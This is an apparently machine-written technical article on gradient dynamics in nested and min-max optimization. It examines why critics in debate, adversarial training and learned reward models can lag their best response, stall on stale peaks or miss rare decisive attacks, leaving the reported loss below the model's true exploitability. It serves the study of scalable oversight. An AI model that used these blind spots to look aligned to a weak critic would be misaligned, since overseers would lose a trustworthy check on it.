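# When alternating gradient updates stop tracking the inner optimum in adversarial alignment schemes

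## Nested optimization and the alternating shortcut

Nested optimization means choosing parameters whose score depends on the solution to a second optimization problem. Mathematicians have studied such problems since the 1950s. Machine-learning researchers use nested optimization to tune training settings, to harden classifiers against attack, and to train generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Several proposals for AI alignment have the same form, in which a model must do well against the best possible opponent, critic or attacker. Finding that opponent again after every change to the model takes far too much computation, so developers train both together in small steps and assume that the opponent stays close to optimal.

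For questions where trainers cannot check a model's answers, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training the model against a second one that attacks its answers in front of a judge. In the shortest version, Alice gives an answer, Bob replies, and the judge picks a winner. Alice's answer is good if Bob has no reply that would turn the judge against it. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and if Bali is better, Bob says Bali and wins. Alice can win against a perfect Bob only by naming the best destination.

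But if Bob never learned to bring up Bali, Alaska wins, and Alice gets the same reward as if Alaska had been right. The training signal alone cannot show whether her answer would survive every criticism or only the ones Bob raised.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built this game for mathematics problems. Alice writes a solution, Bob writes a critique, and a weaker language model with frozen weights votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share.

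### The two problems

Write $x$ for the parameters of the answering model and $y$ for those of the critic, and let $f(x,y)$ be the average share of votes against the answers. The answering model is the outer player, the one its developers want to keep at the end, and it minimizes $f$. The critic is the inner player, and it maximizes $f$. For each $x$ the critic has a best response, also called the inner optimum, and the outer player's true score is its loss against that best response:

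$$y^*(x) = \arg\max_y f(x,y), \qquad \varphi(x) = \max_y f(x,y) = f(x, y^*(x)).$$

Minimizing $\varphi$ is the min-max problem. It is a special case of the bilevel problem, in which the inner player has an objective $g$ of its own:

$$\min_x F(x) = f(x, y^*(x)), \qquad y^*(x) = \arg\min_y g(x,y).$$

Chen, Sun and Yin (2021) point out in *Tighter Analysis of Alternating Stochastic Gradient Method for Stochastic Nested Problems* that setting $g = -f$ recovers the min-max problem. Both formulas treat the best response as a single point, but there can be a set of equally good responses, which causes separate problems.

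### Three ways to train

Full nesting follows the definition exactly. It holds $x$ fixed, runs gradient ascent on $y$ until the objective stops improving, takes one gradient step on $x$, and repeats with the new $x$. If the critic needs $K$ steps to converge each time and the answerer needs $N$ steps in all, training takes $N(K+1)$ gradient steps. With $N = 10{,}000$ and $K = 5{,}000$, that is about 50 million. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, which introduced GANs, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) judged this computationally prohibitive for the discriminator and said it would also overfit on a finite dataset.

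They alternated instead. The inner player takes $k$ steps from wherever it stands, and then the outer player takes one. For $k = 1$:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \beta\,\nabla_y f(x_t, y_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha\,\nabla_x f(x_t, y_{t+1}).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the step sizes. The alternating scheme takes $N(k+1)$ steps, or 20,000 in the example above. The warm start saves steps because the inner player continues from its last state instead of returning to a fixed initial state every round. Goodfellow and colleagues used $k = 1$ because it required the least computation. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020) reports that well-known later GANs used $k = 5$ and $k = 2$.

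Simultaneous updates are cheaper still. Both players step at once, each using the other's old parameters:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \beta\,\nabla_y f(x_t, y_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha\,\nabla_x f(x_t, y_t).$$

That makes $2N$ gradient steps, and *f-GAN* (2016) gets both gradients from a single backward pass through the networks. The update rules for this method and the alternating one differ by only one subscript, and authors often don't distinguish them carefully. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the two networks as updated "simultaneously" in a figure caption, but their algorithm alternates.

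Both shortcuts are justified by the hope that the tracking error stays small. This error is the distance between the current $y_t$ and the best response $y^*(x_t)$, measured in parameters or in payoff. Goodfellow and colleagues expected the discriminator to stay near its optimum as long as the generator changed slowly enough. Irving and colleagues similarly hoped that some form of gradient descent would find approximate equilibria of the debate game.

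Some theory supports the alternating shortcut. Chen and colleagues count the random samples that a bilevel method needs to reach a point that is stationary to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. An older double-loop method takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ inner steps per outer step and $\varepsilon^{-3}$ inner samples in total, while alternating with a fixed number of inner steps takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, alternating needs a hundred times fewer samples, ignoring constants. But the proof assumes that the inner problem is strongly convex, like a bowl with one lowest point, and the training loss of a neural critic is far from strongly convex.

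### The outer gradient

A small step in $x$ changes the outer objective in two ways. It changes $f$ directly, with the inner player standing still. It also shifts the inner optimum, and that shift changes $f$ again. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla F(x) = \underbrace{\nabla_x f(x, y^*(x))}_{\text{direct term}} + \underbrace{\left(\frac{dy^*}{dx}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_y f(x, y^*(x))}_{\text{response term}}.$$

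The awkward factor is $dy^*/dx$, the rate at which the best response moves. At the inner optimum $\nabla_y g$ is zero, and it stays zero as $x$ varies and $y^*(x)$ follows. Differentiating that identity and solving gives

$$\frac{dy^*}{dx} = -\left[\nabla^2_{yy} g\right]^{-1} \nabla^2_{yx} g.$$

The matrix in brackets has a row and a column for every inner parameter. For a critic with a billion parameters it has $10^{18}$ entries, so nobody inverts it directly. Chen and colleagues estimate its inverse from samples. Their method is also called "alternating", but it keeps the response term, which the alternating updates above and the usual recipes for GANs and adversarial training drop.

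In one important case dropping it is harmless. In a min-max problem the inner player maximizes the same $f$ that the outer player minimizes, so at the inner optimum $\nabla_y f = 0$ and the whole response term vanishes. This is the envelope theorem, which machine-learning papers usually call Danskin's theorem:

$$\nabla \varphi(x) = \nabla_x f(x, y^*(x)).$$

It holds when $f$ is smooth, the inner player chooses from a fixed, closed and bounded set, and the maximizer is unique. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives several versions with different conditions, and notes that the one most papers credit to Danskin is due to Bertsekas. Danskin's own theorem allows several maximizers but gives only directional derivatives.

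A payoff from Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, shows both what the theorem gives and how little it promises away from the optimum:

$$f(x,y) = -x^2 + 5xy - y^2.$$

For fixed $x$ the best response is $y^*(x) = 2.5x$, and substituting it gives $\varphi(x) = 5.25x^2$, so the outer player should go to $x = 0$. The direct term is $-2x + 5y$. At $x = 1$ with the inner player at its optimum of 2.5, the direct term is 10.5, which equals the slope of $\varphi$, and a descent step moves $x$ toward zero. If the inner player has lagged and is still at $y = 0$, the direct term is $-2$ and the same descent step pushes $x$ away from the solution. In this example the error in the slope is five times the tracking error, and the sign is wrong once $y$ falls below $0.4x$.

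The theorem's formula can also give the wrong slope, even at the exact optimum, if the inner player's available moves depend on what the outer player does. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2021) shows this with a one-dimensional example. The theorem also requires smoothness, which is less common than it sounds. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invoked Danskin's theorem for adversarial training and acknowledged that their networks don't meet its exact assumptions, but the training loss still fell.

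A change made for other reasons can stop a game from being zero-sum. Goodfellow and colleagues recommended a different generator loss because the original gives weak gradients early in training. With the new loss, the two players' objectives are no longer exactly opposed, and the response term need not vanish. The debate system of Kenton and colleagues has a similar problem because Bob is penalized for critiques over a word limit. At Bob's optimum, the gain from a longer critique balances the penalty, so the gradient of the votes alone need not be zero. The response term may well be small, but the envelope theorem does not guarantee that it is.

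In a general bilevel problem, the response term can be the entire gradient. Let $f(x,y) = (y-3)^2$ and $g(x,y) = (y-x)^2$. The inner player minimizes $g$ by setting $y = x$, so the outer optimum is $x = 3$. But $x$ does not appear in $f$, so the direct term is zero everywhere, and an outer player that follows only that term never moves. *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (Lorraine, 2023) explains that hyperparameter tuning has the same structure, because a hyperparameter (a setting such as the strength of a penalty on large weights) affects the validation loss only through the weights that training produces.

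### Who moves first

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices at which neither player gains by changing alone. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits first to the choice that is optimal given that the follower will best-respond. The two equilibria can differ even in a small game. Suppose the answerer has two possible answers and the critic has time for one line of attack. The entries in the payoff matrix are the answerer's losses and the critic's gains.

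| | Critic checks the arithmetic | Critic checks the assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 4 |
| Answer B | 3 | 1 |

If the answerer commits first, A costs 4 against the best reply and B costs 3, so the answerer picks B and loses 3. If the critic has to commit first, it checks the assumptions, the answerer picks B, and the loss is only 1. No cell of the table is a Nash equilibrium, because in each one somebody gains by switching. (If both may randomize without seeing the other's choice, there is an equilibrium with an average loss of 2.)

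The top left cell is the worrying one. A training run that stopped there would show a loss of 0, but a best-responding critic could inflict a loss of 4. This difference of 4 is the answerer's exploitability, which is how much more a best-responding opponent gains against a fixed player than the current opponent does.

The leader's value is the relevant one for alignment, because a deployed model is fixed before its critics and attackers examine it. Jin and colleagues make the same point about GANs and adversarial training, whose standard formulations are sequential games, although most earlier analysis used solution concepts from simultaneous games. In their payoff above, $(0,0)$ is the Stackelberg solution but not a Nash equilibrium. If $y$ stayed at zero, the outer player's loss would be $-x^2$, so it could lower its loss by moving away from $x = 0$.

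Randomizing does not help the answerer if the critic reads the answer before replying. In the game above, the mixture that holds the average loss to 2 against a critic who can't see the answer plays A a third of the time. Against a critic who can see it, the same mixture loses 10/3 on average, which is worse than always playing B. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) builds this asymmetry into preference training for language models. A follower sees the leader's actual response and tries to improve on it, and the leader gains nothing from randomizing. The paper's theory assumes that the follower best-responds, but its algorithm instead updates both policies with gradient steps on two timescales.

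### Four schemes and their substitutes

Debate and adversarial training are both min-max problems in outline. In adversarial training, the inner player is an attacker that picks a small change to each input to make the classifier fail. Learned critics are usually bilevel, since a reward model or verifier has its own training loss. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes two methods in which the language model is the leader and the reward model is the follower. STA-RLHF uses nested optimization, while SPAC replaces the multi-stage updates with a single-timescale procedure. The last row of the table covers regularizers (penalties added to the training loss) whose values depend on their own optimization. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed one.

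| Scheme | Outer player | Inner player | What the inner player should optimize | What training does in its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Answering model | Critic | The judge's votes against the current answerer | Gradient steps for both roles in the same batch (Kenton and colleagues) |
| Adversarial training | Classifier | Change to each input | The classifier's loss, over all allowed changes | 7 or 40 gradient steps from a random start (Mądry and colleagues) |
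| Learned critics | Language model | Reward model or verifier | Accuracy on the current model's outputs | Occasional or single-timescale updates from the last state |
| Bilevel regularizers | Model | Auxiliary parameters that set the penalty | Their own objective, given the current model | A few gradient steps, sometimes without the response term |

The last column simplifies what happens in practice. Some systems that look like alternating games update both sides at once, and some do not have two sets of parameters to alternate between. Kenton and colleagues train a single policy that plays Alice under one prompt and Bob under another. Roughly half of each batch trains each role, and both halves update the same weights. They also cut the learning rate by a factor of four to keep training stable. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) also trains one policy both to solve problems and to critique,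 though it rewards the solutions for being verifiably correct.

With shared weights $\theta$ an idealized update for the debate game is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\nabla_x f(\theta_t, \theta_t) + \alpha\,\nabla_y f(\theta_t, \theta_t),$$

where $\nabla_x$ and $\nabla_y$ are the gradients through the answering role and the critic's role. A step that makes the critic better also changes the answerer, so the critic cannot catch up while the answerer stands still. Extra inner steps or a larger inner step size, the usual remedies for a lagging opponent, have no direct equivalent here. Finding out how far such a critic is from its best response takes a separate experiment: copy the weights, freeze one copy as the answerer, and train the other as a critic only.

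## When small steps keep up with the inner optimum

An inner player that takes one step per round stays close to its best response as long as each step makes up for the distance added by the last outer step. This depends on how far the best response moves when the outer player moves, and on how much of the remaining distance one inner step covers. If the inner problem has enough curvature, both quantities have simple bounds, which together give step sizes at which one inner step per round is enough.

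### The tracking bound

Suppose that $f$ is $L$-smooth and $\mu$-strongly concave in $y$. Smoothness means that the gradient of $f$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. Strong concavity means that, for every fixed $x$, $f$ curves downward at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction of $y$, so the inner problem has exactly one maximum. The condition number $\kappa = L/\mu$ is large when $f$ is nearly flat in some direction of $y$.

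The formula for $dy^*/dx$ in the previous section, with $g = -f$, multiplies two matrices. The inverse of the curvature has size at most $1/\mu$ and the cross-derivative has size at most $L$, so the best response moves at most $\kappa$ times as far as the outer player:

$$\|y^*(x') - y^*(x)\| \le \kappa\,\|x' - x\|.$$

Now hold $x_t$ fixed and let the inner player take one gradient step of size $1/L$. Along a direction where the hill has curvature $c$, the step removes a fraction $c/L$ of the error. Since $c$ is at least $\mu$, at least $1/\kappa$ of the error goes:

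$$\|y_{t+1} - y^*(x_t)\| \le \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{\kappa}\right)\|y_t - y^*(x_t)\|.$$

Then the outer player moves by at most $\delta$, and the top of the hill moves by at most $\kappa\delta$. Writing $e_t$ for the tracking error $\|y_t - y^*(x_t)\|$,

$$e_{t+1} \le \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{\kappa}\right)e_t + \kappa\delta.$$

The bound levels off at $e = \kappa^2\delta$, where the two effects balance ($e/\kappa = \kappa\delta$). One factor of $\kappa$ comes from the best response moving faster than the outer player, and the other from the inner player's slow climb. With $\kappa = 100$, the inner player may trail the best response by ten thousand outer step lengths.

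This matters because the outer player computes its gradient at $y_t$ when it should use $y^*(x_t)$. Smoothness limits the damage:

$$\|\nabla_x f(x_t, y_t) - \nabla\varphi(x_t)\| \le L e_t \le L\kappa^2\delta.$$

An outer step has length $\delta = \alpha\|\nabla_x f\|$, so if the gradient stays about the same size from one round to the next, the error is at most $L\kappa^2\alpha$ times the gradient's size. When that factor is below 1, a small enough step still lowers the true worst case $\varphi$. With an inner step size of $\beta = 1/L$, the condition becomes $\beta/\alpha > \kappa^2$. For $\kappa = 10$, the inner step size has to be more than 100 times the outer one. Making the inner step size much larger than the outer one is called timescale separation, and the bound explains why it helps.

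### A lag that slower steps shrink

Suppose the payoff is $f(x,y) = xy - 0.05y^2$. As a function of $y$, it has curvature 0.1 and peaks at $y^*(x) = 10x$, so the worst case is $\varphi(x) = 5x^2$. Let the inner step size be 0.1, and let $x$ increase by 0.001 per round. Each inner step removes 1% of the lag between $y$ and $y^*(x)$, and each outer step moves $y^*(x)$ by 0.01. The lag therefore grows until 1% of it equals 0.01, settling at 1 just before each inner step and 0.99 just after. It gets 63% of the way to these values in the first hundred rounds.

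This lag lowers the inner player's payoff by only $0.05 \times 0.99^2$, or about 0.05. The error in the outer gradient is much larger, because the direct term is $y$ itself. Suppose $x$ has just risen to 0.05 from well below zero. The true slope there is 0.5, but the direct term is about $-0.49$, so a descent step would push $x$ away from the optimum at 0, even though the critic is within 0.05 of its best possible score.

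Adjusting either step size can reduce the lag. Taking smaller outer steps to halve the drift also halves the lag. Raising the inner step size to 1, which is $1/L$ here, makes each inner step remove 10% of the error, and the lag before each inner step falls to 0.1, exactly $\kappa^2\delta$. Ten inner steps of size 0.1 per round reduce the lag almost as much.

### Step sizes and rates

*Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2025) gives a full proof with the same ratio. It analyses simultaneous updates with an inner step of $1/L$ and an outer step of $1/(16(\kappa+1)^2L)$, so for $\kappa = 10$ the inner step is nearly 2,000 times the outer one. Lin, Jin and Jordan prove that the run reaches a point where the slope of $\varphi$ is at most $\varepsilon$ within on the order of $\kappa^2/\varepsilon^2$ gradient evaluations, or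 $\kappa^3/\varepsilon^4$ if the gradients are noisy.

The proof bounds the sum of the squared tracking errors over the whole run by the sum of the squared slopes of $\varphi$, so the inner player need not be close to its optimum at every step. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2020), who first gave these rates in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, had warned that closeness at each step is not guaranteed. The constants in the later proof imply that the errors can undo only about 4% of the outer player's progress, apart from a one-off term for a bad starting point.

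The 2020 comparison lists a simple nested method that also needs on the order of $\kappa^2/\varepsilon^2$ gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, so it does no better in this setting. More elaborate nested methods need only about $\sqrt{\kappa}/\varepsilon^2$, which matches the proven lower bound for gradient-based algorithms. In the 2025 experiments, two-timescale updates converged faster than a simple nested method in robust logistic regression on six datasets, where the inner player reweights the training examples. The step-size ratios tested were 10, 100 and 1,000. On a small GAN with a nonlinear generator, however, the plain two-timescale method did worse than the standard optimizers Adam and RMSprop.

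The guarantee covers some point visited during the run, and the algorithm returns one of the visited points at random. It does not cover the last iterate, which developers usually deploy. It also concerns only $x$, so the inner player may still be moving a good deal when the outer player has almost stopped. A point where $\varphi$ is flat also need not be its minimum.

Noise limits how much a larger inner step can help. In the analysis by Chen and colleagues, each inner step multiplies the expected squared error by at most $1 - \mu\beta$ and then adds $\beta^2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient. Even if the outer player stayed still, the expected squared error would settle at up to $\beta\sigma^2/\mu$. A larger $\beta$ therefore reduces the error from the outer player's movement but increases the error from noise. To remove the error from noise, $\beta$ has to shrink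 over time, but then the inner player catches up more slowly, so the outer player has to slow down as well.

In Vivek Borkar's 1997 theory of two-timescale stochastic approximation, the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ of the outer step size to the inner one goes to zero, so the outer player barely moves while the inner player adjusts. Doan (2021), in *Convergence Rates of Two-Time-Scale Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics*, describes the same idea in continuous time. One first treats $x$ as fixed and checks that $y$ settles, then treats $y$ as settled and checks that $x$ descends, and finally bounds how much each affects the other.

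The ratio of the step sizes does not have to go to zero if the best response $y^*(x)$ is smooth enough. Chen and colleagues' assumptions ensure this smoothness, so they let both step sizes shrink at the same rate. For min-max problems, they take on the order of $\kappa$ inner steps per outer step. After $K$ rounds, their bound on the inner player's final expected squared tracking error is of order $1/\sqrt{K}$.

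### What happens with less curvature

Close to a solution, a smaller ratio is enough. In *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, Fiez and Ratliff (2020) call a point where both gradients vanish a strict local minmax if the inner payoff curves down there and the worst case, computed against the nearby best response, curves up. Under mild conditions, every such point has a finite ratio $\tau^*$ above which the dynamics are stable around it. Any other point where both gradients vanish becomes unstable once the ratio is large enough. Jin and colleagues had proved the corresponding result for an infinite ratio. Computing $\tau^*$ requires the second derivatives at the solution, so a developer can't use the theorem to choose a ratio beforehand.

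Li, Farnia and colleagues (2022), in *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent*, found the threshold in terms of $\kappa$. Their hard case is

$$f(x,y) = -\tfrac{L}{2}x^2 + Lxy - \tfrac{\mu}{2}y^2.$$

The first term pushes $x$ away from the solution at 0 at rate $L$. The last term damps the inner player at rate $r\mu$, where $r$ is the ratio of inner to outer step size. The players spiral inward only if the damping rate is larger, which means $r > L/\mu = \kappa$. The payoff $-x^2 + 5xy - y^2$ from the previous section behaves the same way. With simultaneous updates and equal step sizes, the players spiral outward, but with any ratio above 1 and small enough steps, they spiral inward.

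Strong concavity rules out most interesting inner problems, and researchers have looked for weaker conditions. The most popular is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla_y f(x,y)\|^2 \ge \mu\,\big(\varphi(x) - f(x,y)\big).$$

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality allows a nonconcave objective with several global maxima, but the gradient can vanish only at a global maximum. An inner player using gradient ascent against a fixed opponent therefore always converges to one. Whether it keeps up with a moving opponent depends on the ratio of the players' speeds. Doan proves that if both players' problems satisfy the inequality and an equilibrium exists, the continuous dynamics converge exponentially fast at a ratio of ten times the square of a condition number. Mourrat (2026), in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, constructs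 a smooth function for which players moving at equal speeds circle the equilibrium forever. This happens from a whole region of starting points, and can happen even if the outer player's problem is strongly convex. Players who start close enough to the equilibrium still converge.

Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, showed that a ratio of order $\kappa^2$ is both necessary and optimal under an inner PL inequality, provided the ratio is fixed and the step sizes never increase. For any much smaller ratio, there is a game in which the run never reaches a point where the worst-case function $\varphi$ is nearly flat. In this game $\varphi$ is a two-dimensional quadratic bowl, which is easy to minimize on its own, and the gradients have no noise, so the failure comes entirely from the inner player's lag.

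A much larger ratio $\rho$ slows the outer player, so the number of rounds needed grows at least in proportion to $\rho$. It also makes the effects of noise last longer. A random error in the inner player pushes the outer player off course within a time of order $\kappa/L$, measured in accumulated inner step size, but the outer player needs about $\rho/\kappa^2$ times as long to return. Even with the best ratio, Ha's bound is a factor of $\kappa$ worse than the known rate of a smoothed variant of the algorithm when gradients are exact.

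Nobody knows $\kappa$ for a neural critic, and the prescribed ratio has no upper limit when the payoff isn't concave. But these theorems describe the worst case, and results in practice are often better. For example, Li and colleagues trained GANs with equal step sizes and got good images.

### Best responses that jump

If the payoff is concave but not strongly concave in $y$, the best response can jump. Suppose $f(x,y) = xy$ with $y$ between $-1$ and 1. The best response is 1 for positive $x$ and $-1$ for negative $x$, so an arbitrarily small outer step across zero moves it by 2. With $x$ held at $-0.01$ and an inner step size of 0.1, the inner player needs 2,000 steps to move $y$ from 1 to $-1$.

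The inner player's payoff can be close to optimal even when its position is not. At the start of that crossing, it is only 0.02 short of its best possible payoff. For concave problems, Lin and colleagues therefore track the payoff gap $\varphi(x_t) - f(x_t,y_t)$ instead of the distance. They still get a guarantee, though for a smoothed version of $\varphi$ because $\varphi$ itself can have kinks, and the number of gradient evaluations rises to order $\varepsilon^{-6}$. More complicated nested methods need only about $\varepsilon^{-3}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants, the single loop needs a trillion gradient evaluations and the nested methods need a million, so the single loop is a poor choice here.

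In that example nothing stands between the inner player and its new optimum. Now put a valley in the way:

$$f(x,y) = xy - (y^2-1)^2.$$

At $x = 0$, the inner player's objective has two equally high peaks, at $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. A positive $x$ raises the peak at $y = 1$, and a negative $x$ raises the one at $y = -1$. The true worst case has its minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and is at least $|x|$ everywhere.

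The outer player starts at $x = 1$, with the inner player on the positive peak, which is the correct one. The direct term is $y$, which is positive, so the outer player moves left. When $x$ passes zero, the best response switches to the negative peak, but the positive one is still a local maximum and the inner player stays there. The direct term is still positive, so $x$ keeps falling. The positive peak disappears only when $x$ reaches $-8/(3\sqrt{3})$, about $-1.54$. Then the inner player slides to the negative peak, the direct term turns negative, and the process repeats in the opposite direction.

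| Stage | $x$ | Inner player $y$ | Reported loss | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving left | 1 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Moving left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving left | −1 | 0.84 | −0.93 | 1.06 |
| Just before the jump | −1.54 | 0.58 | −1.33 | 1.67 |
| Just after the jump | −1.54 | −1.15 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Moving right | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving right | 1 | −0.84 | −0.93 | 1.06 |

A developer watching the training loss as $x$ moves left would see it fall steadily from 1.06 to $-1.33$ and then jump by 3. The model gets worse during the second half of that fall. At $x = -1$ its exploitability is almost 2, even though the inner player has converged by every local test, with a gradient close to zero and a payoff that curves downward around its current position.

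Slower outer steps don't help, because $x$ still travels between the same two extremes. In the limit of small $\alpha$, a full loop takes $(12 - 8\ln 2)/\alpha$ rounds, or about $6.5/\alpha$, which is 6,500 rounds for $\alpha = 0.001$ and 65,000 for $\alpha = 0.0001$. The average of $x$ over a loop is 0, the right answer, but the last iterate can be anywhere between $-1.54$ and $1.54$.

A wider search helps. If the inner player compared both peaks in every round, it would switch at $x = 0$, and $x would hover within about one outer step of the solution, so smaller steps would again give a better answer. In this example, a cold start from $y = 0$ would also work if the inner player gets enough steps to climb the higher peak, because the gradient there points toward it. A cold start from $y = 1$ would fail in the same way as the warm start.

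A small change by the outer player can trigger a large change in the response. *Greedy Adversarial Equilibrium* (2020) notes that such jumps are common even in very simple functions, and that excluding functions that have them would greatly restrict its results. Much of its proof deals with these jumps.

Both gradients can also vanish at a point where the inner player is not at its optimum. *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain* (Ostrovskii, Barazandeh and Razaviyayn, 2021) gives the payoff $xy - y^3/3$, with $y$ between $-2$ and 2. Both gradients vanish at $(0,0)$, where the reported loss is 0, but moving $y$ to $-2$ would raise the loss to 8/3. The true solution is $x = 1$, where the worst-case loss is 2/3.

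Much of the theory therefore aims at local solutions. Jin and colleagues' definition of a local minimax point requires only a local maximum of the inner problem, which a critic stuck on an old peak can satisfy. The double-peaked game has no such point. Both players' gradients are zero only at $(0,0)$, where the inner player is at a local minimum instead of a maximum, so gradient steps have no stable point to converge to.

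Even local solutions are hard to reach in general. *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems* (Grimmer, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reports convergence, endless cycling and divergence, all within GAN training. *STay-ON-the-Ridge* (Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues, 2022) proposes the first method guaranteed to reach a local min-max equilibrium for smooth payoffs of any shape, but the method needs second derivatives. *Universal Gradient Descent Ascent Method for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization* (2022) describes a method that needs less computation. It smooths both players' updates and stopped the cycling in four standard test problems. Neither method guarantees that the inner player has found its global best response, which an oversight claim requires.

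### Attacks the inner player cannot find

The bounds also depend on the inner player being able to express the best response and on its gradient leading there. In practice, $y^*(x)$ is only the best choice among the parameters its network can take. If a critic is too small to recognize a certain kind of error, it will miss that error even with perfect tracking, and the computed worst case will be too low.

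A capable critic can also fail if it almost never tries the right attack. Suppose it chooses between a useless objection with payoff 0 and a decisive one with payoff 1, and chooses the decisive one with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-y})$. The expected payoff is $p$, and its slope in $y$ is $p(1-p)$. At $p = 10^{-6}$ the slope is also about $10^{-6}$, so the PL inequality could hold there only with $\mu$ below $10^{-12}$. Starting from that $p$, the critic needs about ten million steps to reach one half, even with exact gradients and a step size of 0.1. A trainer who samples critiques would find the decisive one about once in a million tries, and would otherwise see a critic with a tiny gradient and a stable score. This could be why Bob fails to mention Bali in the holiday debate.

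### What goes wrong when an assumption is false

- With too little curvature, $\kappa$ is large and the inner player falls far behind even a slow opponent. With none at all, as in $f = xy$ without limits on $y$, the players rotate around the solution or spiral away from it.
- Without a unique best response, the distance to "the" inner optimum is no longer well defined and $\varphi$ can have kinks. The outer gradient then depends on which optimum the inner player happens to hold, a problem that also arises in meta-learning.
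- Without a global inner search, the inner player can stay on a peak that used to be the highest. The reported loss is too low, and neither smaller outer steps nor more inner steps from the same place will correct it.
- If the outer player moves too fast, the lag grows in proportion to its speed and can reverse the sign of the outer gradient. This is the one failure that smaller outer steps reliably cure, as long as the other assumptions hold.
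- An inner player with too little capacity converges to the strongest attack it can express. More training won't reveal the gap, but a larger or differently built opponent may.
- If the inner player explores too little, the strongest attack stays so rare that its gradient is almost zero, and the inner player appears to have converged. Finding the attack takes a search that does not start from the inner player's current habits, such as one by human experts or by a separately trained critic.

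## Cycling between the two players

An inner player whose payoff has no curvature may have no best response to track. The simplest example is $f(x,y) = xy$ with no limits on either variable. When $x$ is positive, the inner player can always gain by raising $y$, and when $x$ is negative, by lowering it. The only equilibrium is $(0,0)$, and $x = 0$ is the only choice that protects the outer player from unlimited loss.

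### The payoff xy by hand

The outer gradient is $y$ and the inner gradient is $x$, so simultaneous updates with step size $\eta$ give

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t.$$

Squaring and adding the two lines cancels the cross terms:

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$, about 1.005, at every step, and by a factor of 1.64 over 100 steps. Smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it. At $\eta = 0.01$, covering the same angle takes 1,000 steps and increases the distance by 5%.

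With alternating updates the outer player uses the new $y$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_{t+1} \\ y_{t+1} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1-\eta^2 & -\eta \\ \eta & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_t \\ y_t \end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant is $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^2 = 1$, so each update preserves area. The quantity $x^2 + \eta xy + y^2$ never changes, which keeps the players on a nearly circular ellipse. At $\eta = 0.1$ they go round once every 63 steps. While $x$ is positive, $y$ rises, and a positive $y$ pushes $x$ down. When $x$ reaches zero, $y$ is at its highest, so $x$ overshoots.

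On a circle of radius 1, the training loss swings between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ and averages about 0, which is also its value at equilibrium. A developer who smooths the loss curve would therefore see roughly the equilibrium value even though the run never settles.

Timescale separation doesn't help here, because growth and rotation speed depend only on the product of the two step sizes. Speeding up the inner player and slowing the outer one by the same factor only stretches the orbit along one axis. Taking $k$ inner steps against a fixed $x$ is the same as taking one step $k$ times as large. At step size 0.1, the alternating scheme would diverge with more than 400 inner steps per outer step.

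### Imaginary eigenvalues

Close to a point where both gradients vanish, the motion of any smooth game is nearly linear. For very small steps, the matrix

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -\nabla^2_{xx} f & -\nabla^2_{xy} f \\ \nabla^2_{yx} f & \nabla^2_{yy} f \end{pmatrix}$$

turns the players' displacement from that point into their velocity. An eigenvalue $a + bi$ describes a motion that shrinks if $a$ is negative, grows if $a$ is positive, and rotates at speed $b$. Gradient descent on a single loss has a symmetric matrix with real eigenvalues, so it cannot rotate. In a min-max game the two cross terms have opposite signs. Feng, Fujii and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games*, split $J$ into each player's own curvature and the interaction between them, and the interaction part has purely imaginary eigenvalues. In the game $xy$ there is nothing else,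 and the eigenvalues are $\pm i$.

A simultaneous step multiplies the motion by $1 + \eta(a+bi)$. The motion shrinks only if $a$ is negative and $\eta < 2|a|/(a^2+b^2)$. With $a = -0.01$ and $b = 1$, the step size has to stay below about 0.02, so a little curvature makes convergence possible, but only with small steps.

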